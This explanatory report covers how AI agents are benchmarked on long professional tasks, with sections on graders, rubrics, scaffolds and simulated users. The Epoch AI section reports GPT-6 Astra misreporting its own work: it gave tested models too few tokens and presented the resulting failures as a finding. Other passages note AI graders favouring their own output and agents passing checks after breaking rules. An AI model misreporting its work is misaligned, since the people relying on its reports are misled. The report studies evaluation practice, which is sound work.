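Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test with much more material. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects that last several weeks, with nearly 2,000 files, 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. The grader checks each output against a list of criteria and compares its analysis and presentation with those of another model's output. At launch in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

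Each AA-Briefcase task is a separate run, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can handle the effects of their own earlier mistakes. For example, an agent never has to base its week-four forecast on a faulty analysis it wrote in week one. Testing is also expensive. Claude Fable 5 costs more than $31 per task, so running it three times on all 91 tasks would cost over $8,400.

Agents' Last Exam focuses on long tasks and specialised software. Sun and colleagues collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields from professionals, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Most tasks are private, to limit contamination. In the June 2026 results, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 24.0% of the public tasks. (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gives 26.2%, from an earlier version of the paper.) In the hardest group, no agent completed more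 than one of the 38 tasks.

These tasks come from real work but have clear goals. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there is nothing definite to check, but would accept a request to reproduce an existing game. Reviewers also make sure the agent has enough information to do the task. The benchmark therefore supports claims about an agent's ability to carry out a well-specified project, but not about its ability to work out what a client wants.

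*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on whole simulated working days. Each of its 56 simulated companies has nine business systems, 15 colleagues and a handbook of 29 documents (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026, for the handbook figure). Over nine simulated hours, the agent has to handle routine requests and advance a project that includes steps only colleagues in other departments can do, while new events arrive. A program then checks the results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything forbidden. The agent fails the whole day if it misses one duty or takes one prohibited action.

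Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. Because there were only 56 days, the top two scores each have a margin of error of 12 or 13 points. Fairly small differences in reliability on each duty may explain the wide spread in scores. If a day had 20 independent duties, an agent that handled each one correctly 92% of the time would pass 19% of days, and one that did so 98% of the time would pass 67%.

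Scattered information is only part of the difficulty in such tests. In Xuan's software assignments, the requirements are spread across 26 simulated colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it didn't follow up when someone put off answering. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, the share of tests it passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but it didn't complete any more assignments.

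### Whether the gap is closing

Scores on these tests are rising quickly, which is a good reason to expect agents to handle much more long work soon. The best result on Agents' Last Exam rose from 24.0% in June to 45.9% in November. Some of this gain comes from a change in the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the archived leaderboard and 43.4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% and 42.6%, with each model in the same scaffold both times. If these differences are typical, the new tasks account for five to eight points of the 22-point rise, and the rest is still a large gain for five months.

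It is less certain that the gains carry over to real offices, because the clutter built into a test may not resemble the clutter in real files. Brand and Burnham say they can't judge how realistic it is in APEX-Agents. When test designers plant a contradiction, they know how to resolve it, and the files contain a clue. In a real client folder, the correct figure may be known only to someone who has left the company. *WorkWorlds* also notes that the companies in earlier benchmarks have only the systems and data that the tasks need, and lack the history of a real business.

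Constructed tests can also be harder than ordinary work. APEX-Agents used AI models to make its tasks more difficult, and Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed. Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average agent did better than them on everything except discretion, where they were about equal. A pass rate well below 100% therefore doesn't show that an agent is worse than the people who do the work now.

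The accounting firm could find out whether scores on a constructed test rise with scores on its own work. It would save 30 client folders exactly as they were on the first day of a job, then run each new model on both the folders and the test. The two scores may not rise together for every part of the work. Barres and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.30 between a model's general capability and how well it keeps information confidential, compared with 0.87 for the rest of their checks. Higher general scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep the clients' figures confidential.

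### Weak scaffolds

A low score may also be due to the scaffold, as Brand and Burnham suspect of the early APEX-Agents results. The agent had to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackaged well-known Python libraries that the models could probably have used more easily directly. But a better scaffold doesn't always help much. The Remote Labor Index installed more software and greatly extended its original one-hour limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

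Memory is a particular problem in long work. When a session exceeds the amount of text a model can consider at once, many scaffolds replace the earlier part with a summary. OpenAI notes that these summaries can leave out details such as why a fix failed, so the agent may try it again. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text, a difference that a ten-minute test would not reveal.

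Comparisons of the same model in different scaffolds give an idea of the size of the effect:

| Benchmark | Model | Results by scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (pass rate) | GPT-5.5 | Codex 24.0%, OpenClaw 21.1%, Droid 19.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam (pass rate) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Cursor 20.4%, Claude Code 13.2% |
| JobBench (score) | GPT-5.4 | Codex 38.9%, OpenCode 34.6%, OpenClaw 33.1% |
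| JobBench (score) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code 36.7%, OpenClaw 36.6% |

No scaffold is best for every model or every test. Opus 4.7 did worse in Claude Code than in Cursor, even though Anthropic makes Claude Code for its own models. Sun and colleagues find that the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice among well-built scaffolds. They trace roughly three-quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute most of these failures to missing specialist knowledge, which a better scaffold would not supply by itself.

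Other settings also affect scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its APEX-Agents scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard, because the leaderboard runs models at maximum reasoning effort and uses a later version of the tools. A published score should therefore come with the scaffold, its version, the reasoning setting and the limits on time and cost.

How much a weak scaffold matters depends on the claim. If the accounting firm plans to use a particular product, it should test that product as it is, even if the model inside could do better in a different scaffold. A safety team that wants to show a model can't do something dangerous has to try several strong scaffolds and allow generous limits, because a model that fails in one scaffold might succeed in another.

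## Grading work that has no answer key

A program can check whether the accounting firm's ledgers balance, but not whether a report to a client's bank is clear enough to support a loan application. A report, a design or a plan can be good in many ways, so somebody has to judge each one. The tester has to decide who will judge, what they will compare the work with and how good it has to be. The same work can get very different scores depending on these decisions.

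### Choosing a method and a standard

Graders usually either score one output against a rubric or compare two outputs side by side. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and graders mark each one as met or not met. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) describes a benchmark of 400 tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, each with its own rubric. In a side-by-side comparison, graders see two outputs for the same task and choose the better one. This suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, such as whether a slide looks professional. But the better output may still not be good enough to use, as when a partner prefers one of two bank reports but thinks neither is fit to send.

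The standard graders apply matters at least as much as the method they use. Suppose the firm's agent writes 100 bank reports. The partners might find 80 of them usable after a short correction, 60 fit to send unchanged, and 45 at least as good as what the firm's own accountants write. Anyone who quotes one of these figures needs to say which question the partners were answering.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), MIT researchers collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI outputs on over 3,000 text-based workplace tasks, from people who do those jobs. They used a fairly low standard, which was that an output be at least minimally sufficient. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, they estimate that the share of outputs meeting this standard rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. They expect it to take several more years for AI to reach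 similar success rates at a superior level of quality. The study has fewer than six ratings per task, spread over several models, so it is much better evidence about averages across many jobs than about any single task.

A stricter standard is whether the grader would use the work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written. He gave the model about forty comments over two rounds. It added the missing graphs and links, which would have earned points on many rubrics, but Ho still thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

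### GDPval: experts compare AI and human work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's work side by side with a professional's. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client.

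For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI and human deliverables. They saw the request, its reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choice. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Each model therefore needed 1,980 comparisons. These took over an hour each on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

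Experts can also call a comparison a tie, and the way a tester counts ties can change the result considerably. Brand and Burnham give the figures for two OpenAI models in February 2026, from which three different scores follow:

| Model | Wins only | Wins plus half of ties | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 (highest reasoning setting) | 50% | 60.5% | 71% |

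GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten points if only wins count, but by three if ties also count as wins. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human work.

If a score counts ties as well as wins, a model whose work is exactly as good as the professionals' will score above 50%. For example, if experts call 20% of the comparisons ties, the model wins 40% and loses 40%, so it scores 60%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at GDPval's launch, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so experts preferred the human deliverable in the other 52.4%. Testers can keep readers from mistaking 50% for parity by publishing wins, ties and losses separately.

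The comparison was also not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Such clues could have influenced the grades of an expert with strong views on AI. The accounting firm could check for this by asking its partners, after grading each report, to guess whether a person wrote it. If half the reports are by people and half by AI, and the partners guess correctly much more than half the time, the firm should compare the grades of the reports they identified correctly with the grades of the rest.

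Putting all the reports into the firm's standard template would hide more of the clues, but it would also hide real differences in quality, because clients care about layout. Patwardhan and colleagues found that formatting errors were the main reason GPT-5 lost. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points when they told it to check its documents as images and made a few other improvements to the prompt.

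### GDPval-AA: AI judges compare AI models

Few testers can afford 2,000 hours of expert time for each new model. The research company Artificial Analysis runs a cheaper version, GDPval-AA, on the same 220 tasks. AI models judge pairs of outputs from different AI models without knowing which model produced them. From the results, the company calculates Elo ratings, a method developed for ranking chess players. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

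P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings.

On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. A nine-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so either model could be better. The scale is anchored to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The rating formula gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 82% chance of beating that model on a task, but this doesn't show whether the work is good enough to use.

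The first version had a single AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and no human deliverables, so it couldn't produce a win rate against professionals as the original does. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set the human experts' deliverables at about 1000 points. If they would still rate near 1000 on the current scale, the formula implies that the judges would prefer Claude Opus 5.5's work to an expert's more than 99% of the time. But an AI judge's preference isn't enough to establish that human experts would agree. The test is much more useful for comparing models with each other than with human experts.

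### The Remote Labor Index: would a reasonable client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index also compares AI work with a professional's, but the professional's work was done for a paying client. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, took them an average of 29 hours, and cost the clients an average of about $600. In one example that Clark gives in *Import AI 464*, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

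Three judges compare the agent's files with the freelancer's in a web viewer and decide whether the agent's work is at least as good. The instructions ask them to judge as a reasonable client would. This is meant to stop a judge from rejecting a good ring, for example, because they dislike yellow gold. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how well judges do this, or whether they rely on superficial features. It is also unclear how many judges took part in the evaluations after the original paper.

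When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, values that work at $1,720. That is less than $300 per project, about half the average for the index, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

Many of the early failures were easy to judge. Scale AI found that 35.7% of failed submissions had incomplete or malformed deliverables, such as cut-off videos and empty folders. In 45.6%, the work was below the standard a client would accept. As agents submit less incomplete or malformed work, more decisions become close calls, and the choice of judges matters more.

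Clark reports that the best score rose to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. (The Center for AI Safety's figure is 15.8%, a difference of less than one project in 240.) In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The limited number of projects gives that score a margin of error of about 6 points either way, far too small to explain the rise. A change of judges could have a larger effect, because in July an automated judge accepted more than twice as much of the work as human judges did. Anyone comparing scores from different months should therefore check that people judged both.

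A success on this index is good evidence that an agent can deliver a finished project of that kind. But the yes-or-no question doesn't separate near misses from complete failures. An animation with one misspelled caption counts as a failure, just like an empty folder, though a client could fix the caption in minutes.

### Epoch AI's Automation Reports: an employer's own standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six AI models could do its own work, as Mantell and Stewart describe. The models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

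The rubrics list what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means the organisation could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and no model could reliably meet the standard.

Hong and colleagues stress that work at this level would still be rejected or sent back for revision. One reason is that models tend to meet the easier criteria. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its report could have met every criterion for clear writing and good charts and still misled readers.

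A report that meets most of its criteria can also save less work than the score implies. If it meets 13 of 20, someone has to correct the other seven. A reviewer who doesn't already know which seven failed has to check all 20, and fixing one, such as the token budget, may mean redoing the whole experiment.

In November, Epoch AI graded a new set of six models by hand. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general capability index. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard for a contractor in analysing a data centre, so the same work could pass or fail depending on which standard was applied.

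The gap between the top two may reflect what each measure includes. The general index combines benchmarks with fixed scoring rules, while these tasks also require judgement about what matters. Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. Two models could solve the same number of benchmark problems and still differ in these habits.

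Some of the gap could also be chance. Suppose the November test had 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference would then be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would probably be real, but its true size could be anywhere from near zero to more than 30 points.

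The choice of tasks also affects these averages. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful for finding what they can't yet do, but if Epoch AI keeps doing so, the average will understate how much of its work they can take over. Testers should record removed tasks and report them as successes.

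### Agreement beyond chance

All of these scores depend on the graders, so a tester should have at least two people grade some of the same outputs independently. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of outputs on which they make the same decision, though some of that agreement would happen by chance.

Suppose two partners at the accounting firm each judge the same 100 bank reports:

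| | Partner B accepts | Partner B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A accepts | 45 | 15 |
| Partner A rejects | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 70 of the reports, and each accepts 60. If they had made these decisions at random, they would both have accepted 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and both rejected 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so they would have agreed 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

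κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so the partners' 70% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds.

Chance agreement is high when nearly all the work fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects, the Remote Labor Index's best success rate at launch, would agree about 95% of the time. If they each accepted a random 41.3%, they would agree about 51% of the time. A high percentage of agreement on a very hard test is therefore weak evidence that the judges are reliable. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it is imprecise when few projects succeed, because it then depends on a few decisions. It is best to publish the full table along with kappa.

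### How many graders to use

Averaging several graders' decisions reduces the effect of one person's mistakes. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k graders from the reliability r of one:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Both partners accept the same share of reports, so their kappa equals the correlation between their decisions and can serve as r. Three such graders would have a reliability of (3 × 0.375)/(1 + 2 × 0.375), or about 0.64, and reaching 0.8 would take seven. The formula applies to the average of their decisions, such as a score of two-thirds when two of three partners accept a report. A majority vote discards some of that information.

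The formula also assumes that graders' mistakes are independent. Three partners who trained under the same manager may overlook the same fault, and three runs of one AI model are even more likely to. Extra graders then help less than the formula predicts.

The best number of graders per report depends on what the firm wants to measure. If it has 180 hours of partner time and each review takes one hour, it could have three partners judge each of 60 reports or one partner judge each of 180. With an acceptance rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.375 between partners' verdicts, the standard error of the estimated rate is 4.8 percentage points under the first plan and 3.7 under the second. The second plan is better for measuring how often the agent does acceptable work, provided the firm divides the reports among several partners so that one strict partner doesn't decide the result. The first is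 better if the firm needs a dependable verdict on each report. A good compromise is to have one partner judge most of the reports and two judge about a quarter of them, which still lets the firm estimate how often partners agree.

### Errors and real disagreement

Graders may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they have different ideas of good work. Averaging their ratings is a sensible way to handle mistakes. But if half of a company's clients want a two-page report and the other half want twenty pages, averaging makes every report look mediocre, even though each might be excellent for one group.

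To tell the two apart, the firm can return each disputed report to both partners and show each the other's reasons. If Partner A points out that the debt total is wrong and Partner B missed the error, B will probably change the decision. If both accept the same facts and B still thinks the report is too blunt for a bank, they disagree about quality. The partners should record their first decisions separately before they see each other's reasons, because one may give in to a more senior colleague.

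Another check is to give partners some of the same reports again after a few weeks, without telling them. If a partner reverses 30% of their own decisions, that inconsistency alone could explain a similar rate of disagreement with a colleague. If each partner repeats 95% of their decisions but the two agree on only 70%, most of their disagreement comes from stable differences in standards. A difference in strictness alone can cause this, and may be why the software maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had merged.

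The firm then has to decide whose standard counts. For a bank report, it might ask loan officers, since they are the ones who read it. If several standards are legitimate, it can report a score for each, such as 70% acceptance among loan officers and 50% among partners.

### Polish, length and self-preference

Some disagreements come from features that have little to do with how useful the work is. Polish is harder to classify because it is partly a real quality, since a well-designed slide is easier to read. In the original GDPval results, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out ahead overall. This alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong, but it would be a problem if they preferred an attractive spreadsheet with a wrong total.

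The firm can measure this directly by taking 20 accurate, plain reports and making an attractive copy of each with a wrong figure. If graders often prefer the copies, the firm should have them check the figures first and judge the presentation separately.

A longer answer can also score higher because it has more chances to meet the rubric's criteria. An agent that lists 40 business risks will probably mention the five that matter, but a banker would have to pick them out of the list. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* adjusts for length when scoring HealthBench, which grades answers about health against rubrics written by doctors. A tester can also set a page limit or add a criterion for leaving out minor risks.

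AI graders may also favour their own work. In Epoch AI's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. For its long office projects, Artificial Analysis reduces this risk with a panel of three AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one of the three makes each decision, which spreads any favouritism across the judges but doesn't average out mistakes as three independent votes would. The company assigns each rubric criterion to the same judge every time, so every model being tested faces the same judge on that criterion.

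In side-by-side comparisons, a grader may also favor whichever output comes first. An easy check is to show AI judges each pair in both orders. If a judge's choice changes with the order, the tester can count the result as a tie.

### How AI graders compare with experts

OpenAI trained an AI grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An AI grader could agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If every comparison has a correct answer and graders make mistakes independently, two experts who are each right 82% of the time will agree on 71% of comparisons, and a perfect grader will agree with each of them 82% of the time. On the same assumptions, a grader with 66% agreement is right about 75% of the time, so it is wrong in about 25% of comparisons, compared with 18% for an expert.

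Such a grader can still rank models well over hundreds of comparisons if its mistakes don't depend on which model did the work. If it consistently favours long reports, more comparisons will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider their automated grader a full substitute for them.

AI graders appear less reliable when they judge work against an absolute standard. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index was too lenient, and models grading office workdays missed more than half of the failures. A claim that 80% of an agent's work is acceptable therefore needs a sample of human judgements to correct the AI grader's scores.

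For the accounting firm, that means having an AI model grade all 200 reports and having partners grade 60 of them without seeing the model's decisions. The firm can then correct the model's acceptance rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, treating the partners' decisions as correct. It should repeat this for each new agent, because an AI grader that learned to spot one agent's arithmetic mistakes may miss another agent's invented sources.

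### What narrow rubrics catch and miss

Narrow criteria make AI grading more reliable. Graders can easily disagree about whether "The report explains the company's finances well", but any careful reader can check "The report gives total debt on 30 June as £84,000". Brand and Burnham consider AI grading reasonable for APEX-Agents because its rubrics consist mostly of such facts. Developers can also see from a narrow rubric what to fix, and new graders can apply it without years of experience.

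To write a rubric, the firm could ask two partners what made them accept or reject past reports. It would split any criterion that contains two requirements, then decide which criteria a report must meet to pass. Next it would test the rubric on good reports and on copies with deliberate faults, and rewrite any criterion that two graders often disagree about.

As with long tasks, the firm can score work by the share of criteria it meets, or pass it only if it meets all of them. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, requires all of them. In an example shown by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.5 Flash's answer about a group of genetic disorders met 90.9% of the criteria and still failed.

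A rubric can't list every possible fault, and agents make mistakes that its author didn't expect. Fable 5.1's chart in Epoch AI's October test contained so much information that it was unclear. A rubric author expecting missing information might have written criteria only for what the chart should include.

Invented facts are a more serious problem. A legal report can meet every criterion and still cite a contract clause that doesn't exist. In its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis therefore gives no credit to work that contains a material invention, even if it meets the whole rubric. Finding an invention requires checking the report against the original documents, which the rubric graders don't see in Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects. They are instructed to check that a citation is present, specific and well formed, so a precise reference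 to a page that doesn't support the claim can pass.

For these reasons, the firm should also ask an expert for an overall decision on a sample of the work. Suppose 45 of 60 bank reports meet every criterion, but the partners would send only 33 of those to a bank, and they write down why they rejected the other 12. Seven of the rejected reports mentioned a late tax payment in the first paragraph and made a healthy business look close to failure. The firm can add a criterion that the opening must reflect the company's overall condition and regrade the stored reports. The other five rejections have nothing obvious in common, and adding a criterion for each would fit the rubric to these particular reports. The firm should instead keep using the partners' overall decisions to estimate how often such faults occur. It should also check the new criterion on reports the partners haven't seen.

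## Scoring a process in which people take part

A partner who approves a bank report may be approving the joint work of an agent and an accountant. Suppose the agent's draft leaves out a loan. The accountant notices, asks for a new version and rewrites the opening herself. The report passes, and the finished file doesn't show the agent's mistake, so a more careful accountant makes the agent look better.

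A different accountant might have missed the loan. The same accountant will probably be faster by her tenth report, once she knows where the agent tends to make mistakes. If she can choose what to delegate, she may give the agent the clients with tidy records and keep the rest. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's figures on the longest tasks that succeed in real sessions with its models. The paper argues that these figures reflect the combined work of people and models, because users pick tasks that suit the AI, correct its output and solve some parts themselves.

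Because people respond to what the agent has just produced, no two runs are alike. Ai, Do and Wang (2026) add in *HiLSVA* that participants' different backgrounds make it difficult to build large, repeatable benchmarks of such work. They tested their system, which helps scientists turn data into images, with just 12 people.

### Choosing what to score

The tester can score the agent, the person and agent as a pair, or the whole workflow. A claim that one agent is easier to work with than another is about the agents, so the tester should keep the person's part as constant as possible. If the claim is that the firm's accountants write good reports with the agent, the score is for the pair and includes the accountants' skill, so the tester should report who they were and how much practice they had.

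A pair's score also depends on how the person and the system divide the work. Ai and colleagues had each participant use their system at three levels of autonomy. More automation made the work faster, while more involvement gave people better control and oversight. A firm that tests an agent with approval required at every step will learn little about how well its staff would work with the agent if approval were required only at the end.

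A claim about saving the firm money concerns the whole workflow, from the client's first email to the signed report and any later corrections. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, gives the example of an AI scribe that drafts clinical reports. If reports take up a tenth of a clinician's working day, a 9% saving on report writing saves only about 1% of the clinician's time. He thinks better models may not save much more as long as clinicians have to check each report carefully.

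### Simulated users

Many testers replace the person with a simulated user, an AI model that plays the role, to keep the person's part constant. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of this kind, has 115 customer service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In one task, the simulated user is told to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent doesn't see these instructions. It has the shop's rules and tools for looking up and changing orders, and it has to learn the rest by talking to her. When the simulated user ends the conversation, a program checks that the return of the water bottle is the only change to the shop's database and that the agent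 told her the two amounts she could save. The agent passes only if both are true.

A single correct final state makes grading easy, but the simulated user's instructions must settle every choice that affects that state. If they didn't name a payment method, for example, two simulated users might choose different ones, and the agent would fail with one of them. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each shop task more than 40 times and examining the tasks that rarely or never succeeded. As with other end-state checks, an agent can pass despite breaking a rule along the way, for instance by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

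A later version, τ²-bench, also lets the user take actions, for instance when a customer has to change a setting on their own phone. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, Collaborative Gym, which can connect an agent to a simulated or a real user. Collaborative Gym covers only three predefined tasks, but a tester can run the same task with each kind of user and compare the results.

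*UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that the simulated user may also make mistakes, such as revealing information too early, inventing facts or stopping before the task is finished. The agent is then no longer doing the intended task, even if its score stays the same. *UserProxyBench* therefore grades the simulated user separately on whether it does its job as specified. A simulated user can do well on this test and still behave quite unlike a person.

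### How closely simulated users match people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. Their similarity index averages six scores, each out of 100. Four concern behaviour: the user's style, how much information they give at once, how they seek clarification and how they react to errors. The other two concern the agent's success rate and the user's ratings of the agent.

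For each behaviour, they compare a simulated value M with a human value H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If simulated users thanked the agent in 60% of their messages and people did so in 20%, the similarity would be 100 × 40/80, or 50. On the full index, groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap was widest for style, where the scores were 87.4 and 45.1.

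Simulated users tended to give all their details at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. This made the tasks easier, and the agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. They also rated the agent higher than people did. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic users. GPT-5 scored 72.4 on the index, and the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 72.1.

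The people in this study were following written instructions too. A real customer who has lost money may be angrier or vaguer than someone paid to play one, so the true gap could be larger.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, GPT-4o, and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A gap of a few points between two agents therefore means little if their testers used different simulated users.

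They also had people replace the simulated user in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rates with the simulated user were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent therefore averaged 50% with the simulated user, compared with 45.2% with participants in the United States. These averages are close partly because errors cancelled out. At a given level of difficulty, the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. For example, on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

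On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Some of this difference is probably due to how the tasks were chosen. Each simulated rate comes from five runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five about a third of the time.

Testing with a single simulated user can also hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants.

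The accounting firm can use simulated clients to find agents that can't follow its rules or never ask for a missing invoice. Before trusting the success rate, the firm should try several user models, read some of the conversations and have real people do a sample of the same tasks.

### The Oxford trial

A trial at the University of Oxford provides the clearest evidence that a model's own score can mislead. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would,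 mostly internet searches and health websites.

The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated patients:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

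People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

Information was lost at two points. First, people often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added more. Depending on the model, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with over 90% when it had the full description. Second, many people who had seen a relevant condition didn't include it in their answer. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of them were correct, so people had to pick the right one from a list that was mostly wrong.

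This suggests testing any process that involves a person by recording whether the person gave the agent enough information, whether the agent then produced the right answer, and whether the person used it. A better model may help little if most failures happen at the last step.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Simulated patients were also far too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. The scenarios in which simulated patients named relevant conditions most often were no easier for people.

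The trial took place in autumn 2024, and current models may be much better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they couldn't notice a symptom that the description left out. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how today's chatbots perform, but the trial is strong evidence that the gap between a model's performance alone and its performance with a user can be very large.

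### Recordings of real work

For Kolab, Hayati and colleagues asked 50 professionals from 40 occupations to bring problems from their own work, whereas simulations and trials usually give people a task. Each problem had to require at least an hour, five steps and specialist knowledge. The researchers recorded 115 hours of the professionals' screens as they worked, mainly with Claude.

Two annotators then labelled what people did with 692 of the agents' outputs. People adopted 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. In one session, an architect asked Claude for a room layout, then rebuilt it in a design program. The architect kept the zones but corrected how people would move between the lobby and the storage area. A chat log would not have recorded this correction because the architect made it in other software.

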